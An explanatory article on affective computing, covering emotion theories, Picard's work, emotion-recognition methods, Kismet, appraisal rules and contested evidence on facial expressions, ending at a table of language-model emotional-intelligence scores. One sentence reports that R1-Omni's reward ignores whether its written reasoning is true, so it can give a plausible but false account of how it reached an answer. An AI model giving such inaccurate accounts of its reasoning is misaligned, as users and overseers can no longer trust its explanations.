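# Affective computing and whether machines need emotion and sensation to understand situations

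## Emotion, sensation and context: the terms and the argument

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that builds machines to recognise, express, model or influence emotion. Rosalind Picard, an American computer scientist, founded the field in the 1990s. Most of its work is practical, such as software that estimates a caller's mood from their voice or a tutoring program that slows down when a pupil looks frustrated. A broader claim underlies this work, which is that people and other animals grasp what matters in a situation through emotion and bodily sensation, and that a machine without either cannot grasp it as well.

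Situated understanding is the ability to tell what matters in the present situation and to act accordingly. The same smell of smoke, for example, calls for different responses in different places. In a kitchen it probably means burnt toast, and the cook checks the stove. At a campfire people expect it, and someone may move when the wind changes. In an aircraft cabin even a faint trace could mean a serious emergency, and a passenger who notices it should call the crew at once. These situations differ in how likely it is that something has gone wrong, how bad that would be and what anyone could do about it. A smoke detector lacks situated understanding because it responds to burnt toast exactly as it would to a burning house.

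### The vocabulary

Researchers do not agree on what an emotion is. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, cite a review of 92 definitions. Most researchers who study people accept that an emotion has several parts, which change together only loosely. Paul and colleagues list five, and the airline passenger shows all of them. Her attention jumps to the smell and she judges it dangerous (cognition). Her heart speeds up (physiology), her eyes widen (expression), she half rises from her seat (action), and she feels dread (feeling).

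An emotion is a short-lived response to something specific. A mood comes on slowly, lasts longer and has no definite target, like the unease a nervous flyer feels throughout an uneventful journey. Affect is the general term for both, and it also covers the pleasant or unpleasant side of bodily states. Pain, for instance, has a sensory side (where it is, whether it burns or stabs) and an affective side (how bad it is).

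Writers disagree about whether affect has to be felt. West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026), in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, use the word for states that a person experiences. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, use it for good and bad states whether or not the animal is conscious of them, and keep "feeling" for the conscious experience. Paul and Mendl's usage suits a discussion of machines better, because the narrower one would rule out affect without consciousness by definition, and that question should stay open.

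Two scales describe affect of any sort. Valence is how good or bad a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Terror is bad and highly activated, while contentment is good and calm. These scales leave out a lot, though. The standard circular chart of the two, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), puts fear and anger side by side because both are unpleasant and activated, but fear typically drives people away from a thing and anger drives them towards it. Distinguishing them requires appraisal, which is the evaluation of a situation against one's concerns and determines the emotion that follows.

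Sensation is the registering of a stimulus, such as light, an odour or a full stomach. Interoception is the sensation of the body's internal condition, such as hunger, heartbeat or temperature. Eyes and ears each specialise in one kind of signal, whereas the interoceptive system, according to *The Coding Logic of Interoception*, samples mechanical, chemical and thermal signals from blood vessels, bone and body fluids. Some of these signals never reach awareness. *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* gives the example that a person can feel her heart race but cannot feel the acidity of her blood.

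### Four theories of emotion, and what each implies for machines

Basic-emotion theories hold that people evolved a small set of distinct emotions, each a ready-made programme of bodily changes, expressions and actions for dealing with a recurring problem such as a predator. Paul Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with the idea, argued for six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The main evidence comes from experiments in dozens of countries, in which people shown photographs of faces largely agreed on the emotion in each. Critics reply that actors had posed the faces, and that viewers had to pick from a short list of words, which inflates agreement. If the theory is right, engineers can use a camera and a classifier to detect each emotion by its bodily signature, and a machine could have something like fear by running a programme that takes over its resources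 in an emergency.

Appraisal theories emphasize the evaluation. Magda Arnold, who began this line of research in psychology around 1960, thought that people judge an event on three dimensions: whether it is good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. People feel fear when they judge something to be bad, not yet present and hard to avoid. This fits the cabin example and explains why the same smoke frightens nobody at the campfire. Later versions have more dimensions (Richard Lazarus used six, Klaus Scherer and his colleagues sixteen).

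Of the four theories, this one translates most easily into software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant, by the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, that has attracted interest in affective computing. One mechanism compares each new belief with existing beliefs and signals surprise when they clash. Another compares the new belief with existing desires and signals pleasure or displeasure. A voter who expected her candidate to lose and then hears that the candidate won gets both signals at once. A program that stores beliefs and goals could run both comparisons without a body. People also revise their appraisals as events unfold, and *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) concludes that tests of a machine should follow whole exchanges, including how a quarrel escalates and how the parties repair it. A long-running doubt about the theory is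 that much of its evidence consists of people's reports about their own emotions, which may show only what people think makes an emotion appropriate rather than what causes it.

The bodily-feeling theory reverses the usual view that emotions cause bodily changes. In *What is an Emotion?*, William James (1884) argued that seeing a bear directly causes trembling and a pounding heart, and that fear is the feeling of these changes. His central argument was that if we imagine a strong emotion and take away every bodily symptom, only a cold judgement remains. Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the gut reactions in fear and anger are indistinguishable, so they cannot be what distinguishes the two emotions. Later research has not fully settled how much emotions differ in their bodily changes.

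James wrote that without the bodily response we might see the bear and "judge it best to run", but we could not feel afraid. On his account, a machine with no body would lack the feeling and could still reach the right judgement, which contradicts the larger claim. He also limited his conclusion to human beings, and declined to say that a pure spirit would have to live without emotion.

Constructionist theories deny that fear or anger has a fixed pattern in the brain or body. In the best-known version, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and registers the body's state as a blend of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it feels) and arousal (how activated or calm it feels). The brain then makes sense of that blend using concepts learned from experience and culture. Unpleasant agitation, for example, becomes fear when the person applies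 the concept "fear" to it. Critics object that this implies infants and animals have no emotions.

This affects both how machines should recognize emotion and whether they can have it. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), which presents a benchmark for emotion recognition, infers that models should interpret affect in its context and culture instead of relying on a fixed mapping from faces to emotions. To have emotions, a machine would need both the concepts and a body. A system that has learned only from text arguably has the concepts, but it has no bodily state to interpret with them. Not everyone accepts that the body is so central. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* contrasts Barrett's theory with that of the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who holds that an emotion is a state that a reward or punishment produces and that gives action its goal. If Rolls is right,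 the body would seem to be only one source of rewards, and a machine might have emotions based on others.

### Reading an emotion, having one, feeling one

Talk of "emotional AI" often conflates abilities that a system can have separately. Recognition is the ability to identify what someone else feels. A program can label a voice as angry without having any internal state resembling anger, so *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, "artificial emotion", for internal emotion-like states.

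A functional emotion is an internal state that performs some of the functions of an emotion, whether or not the system feels anything. In the cabin, those functions would include breaking off other activity, holding attention on the smell and preparing to act. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) does not count a variable as an emotion just because a programmer named it "fear". It requires at least a specific set of control features, while acknowledging that human emotional life contains far more. Researchers are still investigating whether language models already have functional emotions.

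Feeling is the conscious experience of emotion. Some evidence suggests that an emotional reaction does not always need awareness. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, describe an experiment that showed people happy or angry faces for 30 milliseconds, each followed immediately by a neutral face, so that nobody consciously saw the first one. The viewers' facial muscles still reacted in a way that matched the hidden expression. This small reaction is far from showing that a whole episode of fear could function without being felt. Paul and Mendl think on theoretical grounds that it might, because states of positive or negative valence could steer an animal towards food and away from danger without being conscious. Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret also say in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2025) that emotion does not necessarily depend on feeling. But they define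 emotion as a bodily regulatory response that promotes survival, so separating it from feeling does not make it easy for a machine to have emotions.

### The argument

Language models are one of two kinds of AI system that come up repeatedly in this debate. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models.

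In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. Many such programs also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from a given state.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Because this definition is based on performance, a system could meet it without feeling anything, provided that the performance does not require feeling.

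With these terms in place, the larger claim becomes an argument in five steps.

1. Acting well in an open-ended world requires telling what matters.
2. In humans and animals, affect and sensation do much of this work.
3. Nothing without affect and sensation can do it as well.
4. Machines as now built lack affect and sensation.
5. Superintelligence requires this ability, at a level no lower than the human one.

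Therefore machines as now built cannot become superintelligent.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 together lead to the conclusion. Step 1 gives a reason to believe step 5, and step 2 gives a reason to believe step 3.

Few people will dispute step 1, since there is always more to notice than an agent can examine (a difficulty known as the frame problem). Step 2 has wide support among theorists who agree on little else. Van Heijst and colleagues found that basic-emotion theorists and constructionists largely agree that emotion serves to produce the best response in specific circumstances. They add that direct experimental evidence of this is mostly lacking, and that a convincing test for fear might involve putting people in real danger, such as by releasing hungry lions into a crowded square.

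Most of the dispute is over the move from step 2 to step 3. Animals use affect to find what matters, but this does not show that affect is the only means. James's example of an observer who feels no fear but judges it best to run from the bear is at least a coherent description of another means. A defender of step 3 has to explain what would go wrong for that observer. Perhaps he would reach the right judgment too late, or would never have picked out the bear as the thing to think about.

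Step 4 depends heavily on the definitions, though it sounds obvious. Nobody knows how to check it if "affect" means feeling, but experiments can test it if the word means a state that functions as affect does. Paul and Mendl define affective states in animals as those that rewards and punishers, or signs of them, bring about, where a reward is "anything for which an animal will work". Without the word "animal", that comes uncomfortably close to describing a reinforcement-learning program, although Paul and Mendl assume that a nervous system underlies these states. Sensation raises a similar problem. Robots have cameras and microphones, and a laptop measures its own temperature and slows its processor when it overheats. Anyone who declines to call that crude interoception needs a reason, and the usual one is that nothing is at stake for the laptop.

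Step 5 depends on the word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition, which allows a few exceptions. A system that was worse than people only at comforting the bereaved might still meet the definition. But if nearly every domain involves telling what matters, as step 1 suggests, a system that can't do so would fall short in too many domains to meet it.

The conclusion describes an obstacle, a word people use in at least three senses. An obstacle might be impossible in principle for a machine of any design to overcome. Present methods might be unable to overcome it, even in larger systems, while some other design might succeed. Or it might only make progress slower or more expensive, so that present methods would eventually succeed with more data, more computing power or more correction by people.

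As it stands, the argument supports only the claim that present methods face an obstacle, because step 4 is limited to machines as now built. To show that machines cannot understand situations even in principle, step 4 would have to be that no machine could ever have affect or sensation, a much stronger claim that needs its own defence. The mildest version of the argument weakens step 3 to the claim that nothing without affect and sensation can tell what matters as quickly or with as few resources. Evidence that a machine needs a million examples to tell the kitchen from the cabin, while a child needs a handful, would support this weaker step but would not prove the original.

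## What affective computing is and how it works

Engineers worked on emotion in separate projects for years before Picard gave the work a common name and purpose. Schuller and Schuller (2018), in *The age of artificial emotional intelligence*, trace it to 1978, when John Williamson filed the first patent for recognising emotion in speech. Janet Cahn was adding emotion to synthetic voices by 1989, and in 1992 Hiroshi Kobayashi and Fumio Hara published neural networks that recognised six basic facial expressions.

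### Picard's two aims

Picard's 1995 technical report *Affective Computing* defined the subject as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Picard's 1997 book of the same title changed "influences" to "deliberately influences", so a computer does not qualify merely because it frustrates its owner by crashing.

She chose "affective" partly because she feared that the word "emotion" would ruin her career, as she recalled in a 2024 interview on the computing podcast ACM ByteCast. The broader word also covered states such as interest, boredom and frustration. These matter a great deal to computer users, but emotion theorists at the time left them off their lists of emotions.

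One aim of affective computing was to build machines that respond to people's emotions. Picard's main example is a computer piano tutor. If the pupil is frustrated and making many mistakes, the tutor slows down and encourages her. If she seems distressed but plays every note correctly, she may be playing a requiem, or a key may be sticking, and the tutor might ask her about it afterwards. Picard wanted the tutor to detect frustration early enough to try something else before the pupil gave up, not simply to keep her happy.

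Picard was cautious about her other aim, building machines that use something like emotion in their own decisions. In the 1995 report, she sorted computers by whether they can perceive affect and whether they can express it. She left out computers that act on their own emotions because she thought the ethical and philosophical questions were beyond the report's scope. She took up the subject two years later. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had described patients with frontal-lobe damage who scored normally on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions. Picard thought AI programs were a lot like these patients, with plenty of expert knowledge but no sense of which possibilities deserved attention. She concluded that to decide well, computers "will have to have emotions or emotion-like mechanisms".

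This is an early, milder version of the larger claim, since an emotion-like mechanism could work without anyone feeling anything. When Picard wrote in 1995 of a computer "having" emotions, she meant it only as a description. A programmer might use the label "frustration" for the state of having received too much conflicting information. She doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, but she would have bet that they would become better than people at faking them. She also wrote in *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999) that not every machine needs emotional abilities, since some are useful as rigid tools and can stay that way.

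Picard still holds that computers do not feel, think or have conscious experience as people do, but that programmers can make them behave with more emotional intelligence (Church Times interview, *Rosalind Picard, academic, inventor*, 2023). She also still credits the brain's emotion systems with making people more rational and adaptable, and told ACM ByteCast that this discovery drew her to the subject. She now worries about how companies use the technology. According to a podcast summary from The Gospel Coalition, she thinks AI can imitate empathy while feeling nothing, and is alarmed by companion chatbots. In July 2026, according to a profile on the archive CEOInterviews.AI, *Rosalind Picard*, she accused large AI companies of using chatbot empathy to addict people and to attach children to technology.

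### How a system recognises emotion

Picard (2003) wrote in *Affective computing* that researchers had built machines that recognised, expressed and modelled emotion. Recognition has had the most attention. Nobody can observe another person's emotional state directly, so Picard's 1995 report treats emotion as a hidden state that a program infers from signals it can measure. All of these signals can also change for reasons other than emotion.

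| Signal | What the system measures | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Muscle movements, such as raised cheeks and lip corners | A polite smile |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, speed | A noisy room |
| Skin conductance | Tiny changes in sweat | Hot weather |
| Heart rate | Time between beats | Climbing stairs |
| Text | Words and what came before them | Sarcasm |

In the 1990s, Picard and her colleagues walked around the MIT Media Lab wearing some 50 pounds of computers and sensors. The equipment recorded their surroundings as well as their bodies, because a racing heart alone doesn't show whether someone is walking faster or standing still as a threatening stranger approaches.

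The signals also arrive at different rates. A microphone takes more than 8,000 readings a second and a video camera usually fewer than 100, while software that analyses the words typically updates its results less than once a second. A system that combines them needs a common rate. Schuller and Schuller put the typical rate at one emotion estimate every one to ten seconds.

Next, people watch or listen to recordings and label the emotion they perceive. Sometimes the person in the recording also reports what she felt. The two can differ, as when a pupil hides her frustration from her teacher. A system trained only on observers' labels learns how people appear to others. Early collections of recordings relied heavily on actors, who gave clean, exaggerated examples. Recordings of ordinary life are closer to what a system will process in use, but the emotions in them tend to be weaker and the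 sound and picture worse.

The program then has to turn each recording into numbers it can learn from. Engineers used to choose these features by hand. For a voice, they might compute the average pitch, the pitch range and the length of the pauses, and discard the rest. Newer systems take in the raw sound or video, and a neural network learns which patterns help predict the labels. The network can pick up cues that no engineer thought of, including accidental ones, such as the sound of a microphone that was used to record most of the angry speakers.

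In the prediction step, the program estimates how probable each emotion is. One way to do this is with a hidden Markov model, which Picard proposed in 1995. The model has a few possible emotional states, a probability of moving from each state to another, and a probability of each observation in each state. Suppose a piano pupil starts out interested. From one moment to the next, an interested pupil has a 10% chance of becoming distressed, and a distressed pupil has a 20% chance of becoming interested again. Her voice sounds strained 10% of the time when she is interested and 60% of the time when she is distressed.

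The microphone now picks up one strained remark. The chance that she stayed interested and sounded strained anyway is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that she became distressed and sounded strained is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability of distress is therefore 0.06 / (0.09 + 0.06), or 40%, so the tutor would still guess that she is interested. If her next remark is strained too, the same calculation, starting from the new probabilities, raises distress to about 79%. The same evidence counts for more the second time because the first remark already made distress more likely.

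Neural networks have largely replaced such models, but they still produce probabilities. We Demain's *Informatique affective* explains that the system calculates the probability that someone is, for example, satisfied or bored, without feeling anything itself.

Picard argued that affective computing can work even though people differ in how their bodies react. She compared it to speech recognition, where a computer that understands only its owner's speech is already useful. A personal computer likewise only has to learn one person's patterns in situations it can detect. Early results gave her some support. Singularity University quotes Jennifer Healey and Picard's 2002 description of a system that told eight emotional states apart with 81% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The recordings came from a single person who was expressing the emotions on purpose, so they provide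 little evidence of how well the system would work with strangers.

Finally, the system has to act on its estimate, and the right response depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Picard told ACM ByteCast that she always began her machine-learning course with these consequences and that much of the field has since dropped them. In one of her examples, an autistic child can use a skin-conductance sensor to learn to notice tension building before an outburst, and a small error in the signal does little harm. In the other, a watch that calls for help during a seizure has to be far more accurate, because the wearer could die if it misses a seizure and will presumably stop wearing it if it goes off whenever she moves her wrist.

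### Labels and ratings

A system can describe an emotion by naming a category, such as one of Ekman's six basic emotions, or by rating it on scales. The usual scales are valence and arousal, and many systems add dominance, which is roughly how much in control the person feels. Dominance helps distinguish fear from anger, which have similar valence and arousal, because fear is low in dominance and anger is usually high.

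Categories are easier to act on than ratings. A call centre can send every "angry" caller to a supervisor, but it's unclear how it should respond to a valence of −0.3. Ratings can track an emotion as it rises and fades, while categories force a choice when someone is both sad and relieved, and "angry" can mean anything from irritation to rage. The choice between categories and ratings also affects which signals are useful. According to Schuller and Schuller, the sound of a voice carries information mainly about arousal and dominance, while facial expressions and words relate strongly to valence. A system that only picks up a shout may detect that a person is excited, but not whether her team has won or lost.

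For categories, researchers can count how many labels the program got right. For ratings they need a measure of how closely two series of numbers agree, and ordinary correlation is too lenient. It checks only whether the two series rise and fall together, so a program could be far too cheerful throughout and still get a perfect score. Researchers therefore often use the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989:

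2·r·sx·sy / (sx² + sy² + (mx − my)²)

Here x is the program's ratings, y is the human ratings, and r is the ordinary correlation between them. Their standard deviations (how widely each series spreads) are sx and sy, and their means are mx and my. A score of 1 means the two series are identical.

Suppose people rate a pupil's valence at five moments as −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. A program rates the same moments as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its ratings change by the same amounts as the people's, so r is 1, but each is 0.4 too high. Both series have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.08, and their means are 0 and 0.4. The top of the formula is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16, and the bottom is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.32. The constant offset therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

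The penalty makes sense for the tutor. If the tutor steps in whenever valence falls below −0.3, this program would never trigger it, because its lowest rating is 0. The coefficient also penalises ratings that vary too little. A program that got the average right but made every swing half as large as it should be would score 0.8. A high score shows only that the program agrees with its human raters, not that they judged the pupil correctly. Psychologists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, in Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), stress how much judging emotion correctly depends on context.

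### How a machine expresses emotion

A computer's emotional expression can be very simple. Picard's 1995 example is the little face on a Macintosh screen that smiled when the user put in a disk. The smile gave users a moment of pleasure, but it corresponded only to the disk's arrival inside the computer.

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, connected its expressions to an internal state. It had large eyes, movable ears and red lips, and it babbled instead of speaking. Breazeal gave it drives for company, stimulation and rest. The program acted to keep the level of each drive within limits, as the body does with temperature. Too little company made Kismet seek out a face, and too much stimulation made it withdraw.

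Kismet detected events through cameras and microphones. It couldn't understand words, but it could tell praise from scolding by the melody of the voice. The program gave each event a value for arousal, valence and stance (whether to approach or withdraw), then combined these with the state of the drives to get a point in a three-dimensional space. Breazeal had assigned facial postures to different regions of this space, and Kismet's face blended the postures nearest to the point.

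When a visitor waves a toy too close to Kismet's eyes, its arousal goes up, its valence goes down and its stance shifts towards withdrawal, which moves its emotional state into the region for fear. The eyes widen, the ears fold back and the head pulls away. Most visitors react to this display by moving the toy back, which returns stimulation to its normal range, and Kismet's face relaxes.

Kismet's fear therefore did a little of what fear does for an infant, which is more than the Macintosh's smile did. But Breazeal had decided in advance which few events mattered and how much, and the robot would have run just as well if every visitor had ignored it.

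Designers mostly wrote rules to produce expressive behaviour in machines. Schuller and Schuller found in 2018 that emotional speech and animated faces still relied largely on such rules, although developers had begun to train neural networks on recorded voices instead.

### How a program works out which emotion fits

Emotion modelling derives emotions from a situation rather than from facial expressions. The most widely used scheme comes from *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), by the psychologists Andrew Ortony and Gerald Clore and the cognitive scientist Allan Collins. It is an appraisal theory, set out clearly enough for programmers to turn into rules. In this theory, people judge the consequences of events by their goals, the actions of agents by their standards, and objects by their tastes. The scheme derives 22 types of emotion from these three kinds of judgement.

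A piano exam shows how the rules work. The program stores a pupil's goal of passing and gives it an importance of 0.8 out of 1. Before the exam, she thinks she has an even chance of failing. Because failure would be bad for her and hasn't happened yet, the rule for a bad prospect produces "fear". The scheme makes fear stronger the more the outcome matters and the more likely it seems, so a simple program might multiply 0.8 by 0.5 to get a fear strength of 0.4.

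The examiner then announces that the pupil has passed. The program checks the event against the goal and classifies it as desirable. It also checks whose goal this is, since a rival's success would lead to emotions such as resentment or being happy for someone. The goal is the pupil's own, so the program produces "joy". It also finds a stored fear that the news has just disproved, and the rule for a feared event that does not happen produces "relief". If the program has a record that her teacher gave her extra lessons, it classifies this action as praiseworthy, and a praiseworthy action with a desirable result produces "gratitude" towards the teacher.

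Game designers use rules like these to make characters react believably, and the rules can also help computers recognize emotion. Picard imagined a computer that receives the winning lottery number, matches it to the one its owner played, and predicts that she will be elated. If she walks in looking distraught, perhaps because she can't find the ticket, the computer has to correct its prediction based on how she looks. People also seem to judge emotion from both the situation and the person's appearance, using each to fill gaps in the other.

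A program of this kind needs no body and can get from an event to a sensible emotion word in a few steps. But a person did most of the difficult work before the rules ran, by telling the program that the pupil wanted to pass, how much she wanted it, that the announcement affected this goal and that the teacher's extra lessons were relevant. The program is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a machine can evaluate a situation without affect. In a real conversation, thousands of facts might bear on dozens of goals, and the rules provide no way to choose which facts to look up.

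### What language models have changed

Multimodal language models, which take in images and sound as well as text, have merged several of these stages. Earlier systems usually had separately trained components for the face, the voice and the words, another component to combine the results, and a set of rules to choose the response. A developer can now give one general model the video, the sound and the conversation so far, ask it in plain language how the speaker seems to feel and why, and have it write the reply.

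Emotion labels have also become more detailed. *AffectGPT* (2025), by Zheng Lian and colleagues, describes a model trained on about 115,000 clips labeled with written descriptions instead of a short list of categories. The descriptions cover more than 2,000 emotion terms, so the model can label someone "embarrassed but amused" where an older system was limited to labels such as happiness or surprise. AI models wrote most of the descriptions with human guidance, which makes such a large collection practical, but the new model can also learn the older models' mistakes.

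In *R1-Omni* (2025), Jiaxing Zhao, Xihan Wei and Liefeng Bo used reinforcement learning instead. Their model takes a video clip, writes out reasoning about the images and sound, and then names an emotion. It receives a reward when the emotion matches the human label and the answer has the required format. The written reasoning lets a user check whether the model relied on a trembling voice or a frown. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true, so a model can name the right emotion and give a plausible but mistaken account of how it reached that answer.

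These models can use much more of the situation than a classifier that receives only a cropped face. They can take into account that people often cry at weddings and that "fine" at the end of a quarrel rarely means fine. They still depend on human judgements, from both the labels and the enormous amount of text in which people describe one another's feelings. Picard told ACM ByteCast that large language models had made amazing progress but stood on "a shaky foundation", because truth and integrity were not part of it.

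Ordinary users have also come to notice emotional expression in AI models. In *The workplace learns to feel*, an article for IBM's newsletter, Brodsky recalls that OpenAI replaced a popular model with a more capable but colder one. Some users complained that it felt like losing a friend, and OpenAI partly reversed the change.

### Where people use it

Some of the best-tested products are in health care. Empatica, a company that Picard co-founded, sells a watch that detects convulsive seizures by analysing movement, temperature and signals from the nervous system. It was the first AI-based smartwatch that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared for monitoring seizures, according to MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind W. Picard*. The watch grew out of Picard's attempts to measure emotion through the skin. It doesn't identify emotions, but some of the same bodily signals change sharply during a seizure.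 Researchers also use wearable sensors to study autism, depression, sleep and stress.

Cameras in cars monitor the driver's eyes for signs of drowsiness, and European rules have required attention monitoring in new vehicles since July 2026, according to We Demain. Advertisers test how viewers react to commercials, and customer-service software monitors calls for signs of frustration. More than a quarter of the world's 500 largest companies use technology from Affectiva, another company Picard co-founded, according to her MIT Media Lab page. Online courses adjust their pace to how engaged a student appears. The Munch museum in Oslo helped develop an installation that analyses visitors' faces as they look at the paintings and gives them a postcard of their emotional data.

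Offices are a newer and more contentious market. Brodsky describes a virtual assistant from Aniket Bera's laboratory at Purdue University that joins meetings, looks for slumped posture and wandering eyes, and may suggest slowing down. Nick Haber's group at Stanford puts AI agents into workplace chats to point out messages that everyone has ignored. Critics in the same article worry about software that fakes empathy or misreads people when a job is at stake.

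Nearly all of these products are designed to respond to human emotion, which was one of Picard's aims. Her other aim, to give machines emotion-like mechanisms that improve their own thinking, has received far less attention. In 2018, Schuller and Schuller found only scattered attempts, such as neural networks with an "anxiety" setting that makes them learn more from their latest mistakes when a pattern is new.

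## How well machines read emotion in context

Most affective computing products infer emotion from outward signs, especially the face, and psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, reviewed the evidence for Ekman's six basic emotions. They concluded that facial movements do not match these emotions reliably enough to justify inferring what a person feels, either in the laboratory or in everyday life.

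### What a face reveals

Barrett and colleagues use two measures to assess the usual view that faces reveal emotions. Reliability is how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion, such as how often angry people scowl. Specificity is how well the face singles out that emotion, so it falls if people also scowl for other reasons. They counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for the usual view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

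People do not reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion. A meta-analysis of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, found that they did so in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 33 of 174 gave the full, cheek-raising smile that is supposed to show real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

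Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often people make the face without having the emotion. Barrett told the Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating. If 100 of 1,000 office workers are angry, about 25 of them will be scowling. If one in ten of the other 900 is also scowling, there will be 115 scowls, and only 22% of them will come from angry people. If only one in a hundred of the others is scowling, the figure rises to 74%. A company that sells a scowl detector can't know which rate applies without measuring how often people scowl where the detector will be used.

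Some psychologists think the critics are too pessimistic. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), whose earlier work supplied the review's reliability figures, reported an average effect size of only 0.13 in studies that looked for the complete expected expression, and concluded that emotions had no meaningful association with those expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) that the same analyses show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

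Both sides could be right about the numbers. The review gives an average correlation of 0.31 between the intensity of an expression and the emotion, which is respectable for psychology and good evidence that the two are connected. But a correlation of that size leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained, so it is a poor basis for judging what one employee feels at a particular moment. Basic-emotion theorists attribute much of the variation to people controlling or masking their expressions. That may save the theory, but it doesn't help a machine identify the emotion when the camera records only the masked expression.

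Larger studies have helped the defenders. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) used 45,231 facial reactions from people in North America, Europe and Japan to predict at least 12 dimensions of the feelings they reported. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate what each one conveyed. Using a neural network, they found 28 dimensions of meaning, 21 of which were highly similar across the countries. Cowen and Brooks, who led the studies, work for Hume AI, a company with a commercial interest in reading expressions.

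These two studies address different questions, which Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, say researchers often confuse. Researchers can ask which faces people make during an emotion, how accurately others infer that emotion, or how people respond to a face's appearance, whatever the person feels. Brooks and colleagues studied responses to appearance, so their result is useful for designing an animated character who should look amused, but it doesn't establish that a customer who looks amused is amused.

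### The same face on another body

Some psychologists who defend the view that people signal their emotions no longer rely on the face alone. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also count voice, gaze, posture and touch as evidence.

Experiments by the psychologist Hillel Aviezer and his colleagues show how much the body affects the way people read a face. They placed photographs of disgusted faces on bodies in different poses. When the body looked angry, viewers labelled the face as angry on 80% of trials, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. In another experiment, the disgusted face appeared either on a man holding soiled underwear or on a bodybuilder showing off his muscles. Viewers judged the expression negative 80% of the time with the underwear and never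 with the bodybuilder. Context can also improve accuracy. Viewers recognised isolated disgust faces 65% of the time, but *Asymmetries of Influence* reports that this rose to 91% when other cues were available.

*Compositionality in the language of emotion* describes another study by Aviezer's group, which used photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers could tell winners from losers by their bodies, but the faces alone gave them little information. A later paper, *Can We Distinguish Emotions from Faces?*, confirmed that faces at such peaks of emotion do not clearly show whether the emotion is good or bad. It also found that people's eyes moved differently when a face and body did not match, so viewers may pick up some information from the face without being able to use it in their ratings.

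These pictures are extreme cases, and the body doesn't always outweigh the face. *Faces and bodies in emotion recognition* concludes that people give more weight to whichever cue is clearer. They may need little else from the scene to read a plain smile across a dinner table.

A classifier that receives only a cropped face must give the same answer whenever the face is the same. However much data it learns from, it can't be right about both the man with the underwear and the bodybuilder, who have the same face but express different emotions. Standard testing can miss this problem if the people who labelled the test pictures also saw only cropped faces. The classifier can then score well by matching labels that those people would have changed if they had seen the whole photograph.

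Engineers have responded by building systems that analyze the surrounding scene as well as the person. In 2017 Ronak Kosti and colleagues introduced EMOTIC, a dataset of photographs of whole scenes in which annotators labeled people's apparent emotions. Their model combined the outputs of two networks, one that analyzed the person and one that analyzed the full picture. In 2019 Jiyoung Lee and colleagues built a two-network model in which one network receives the image with the face masked, so it has to use the rest of the scene.

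Using context introduces new errors. A network trained on party photographs may learn to associate balloons with happiness and then mislabel a miserable child at a party. The labels still come from observers, who see only the picture.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

Written tests avoid the problem of faces by describing the situation in words. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six language models (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Copilot 365). Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies. Most of those people were students, and the rest were mainly online workers and university staff.

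| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Say what someone most likely feels, or what caused it | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and research on emotional cues | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in difficulty | Expert judgement | 52% | 78% |
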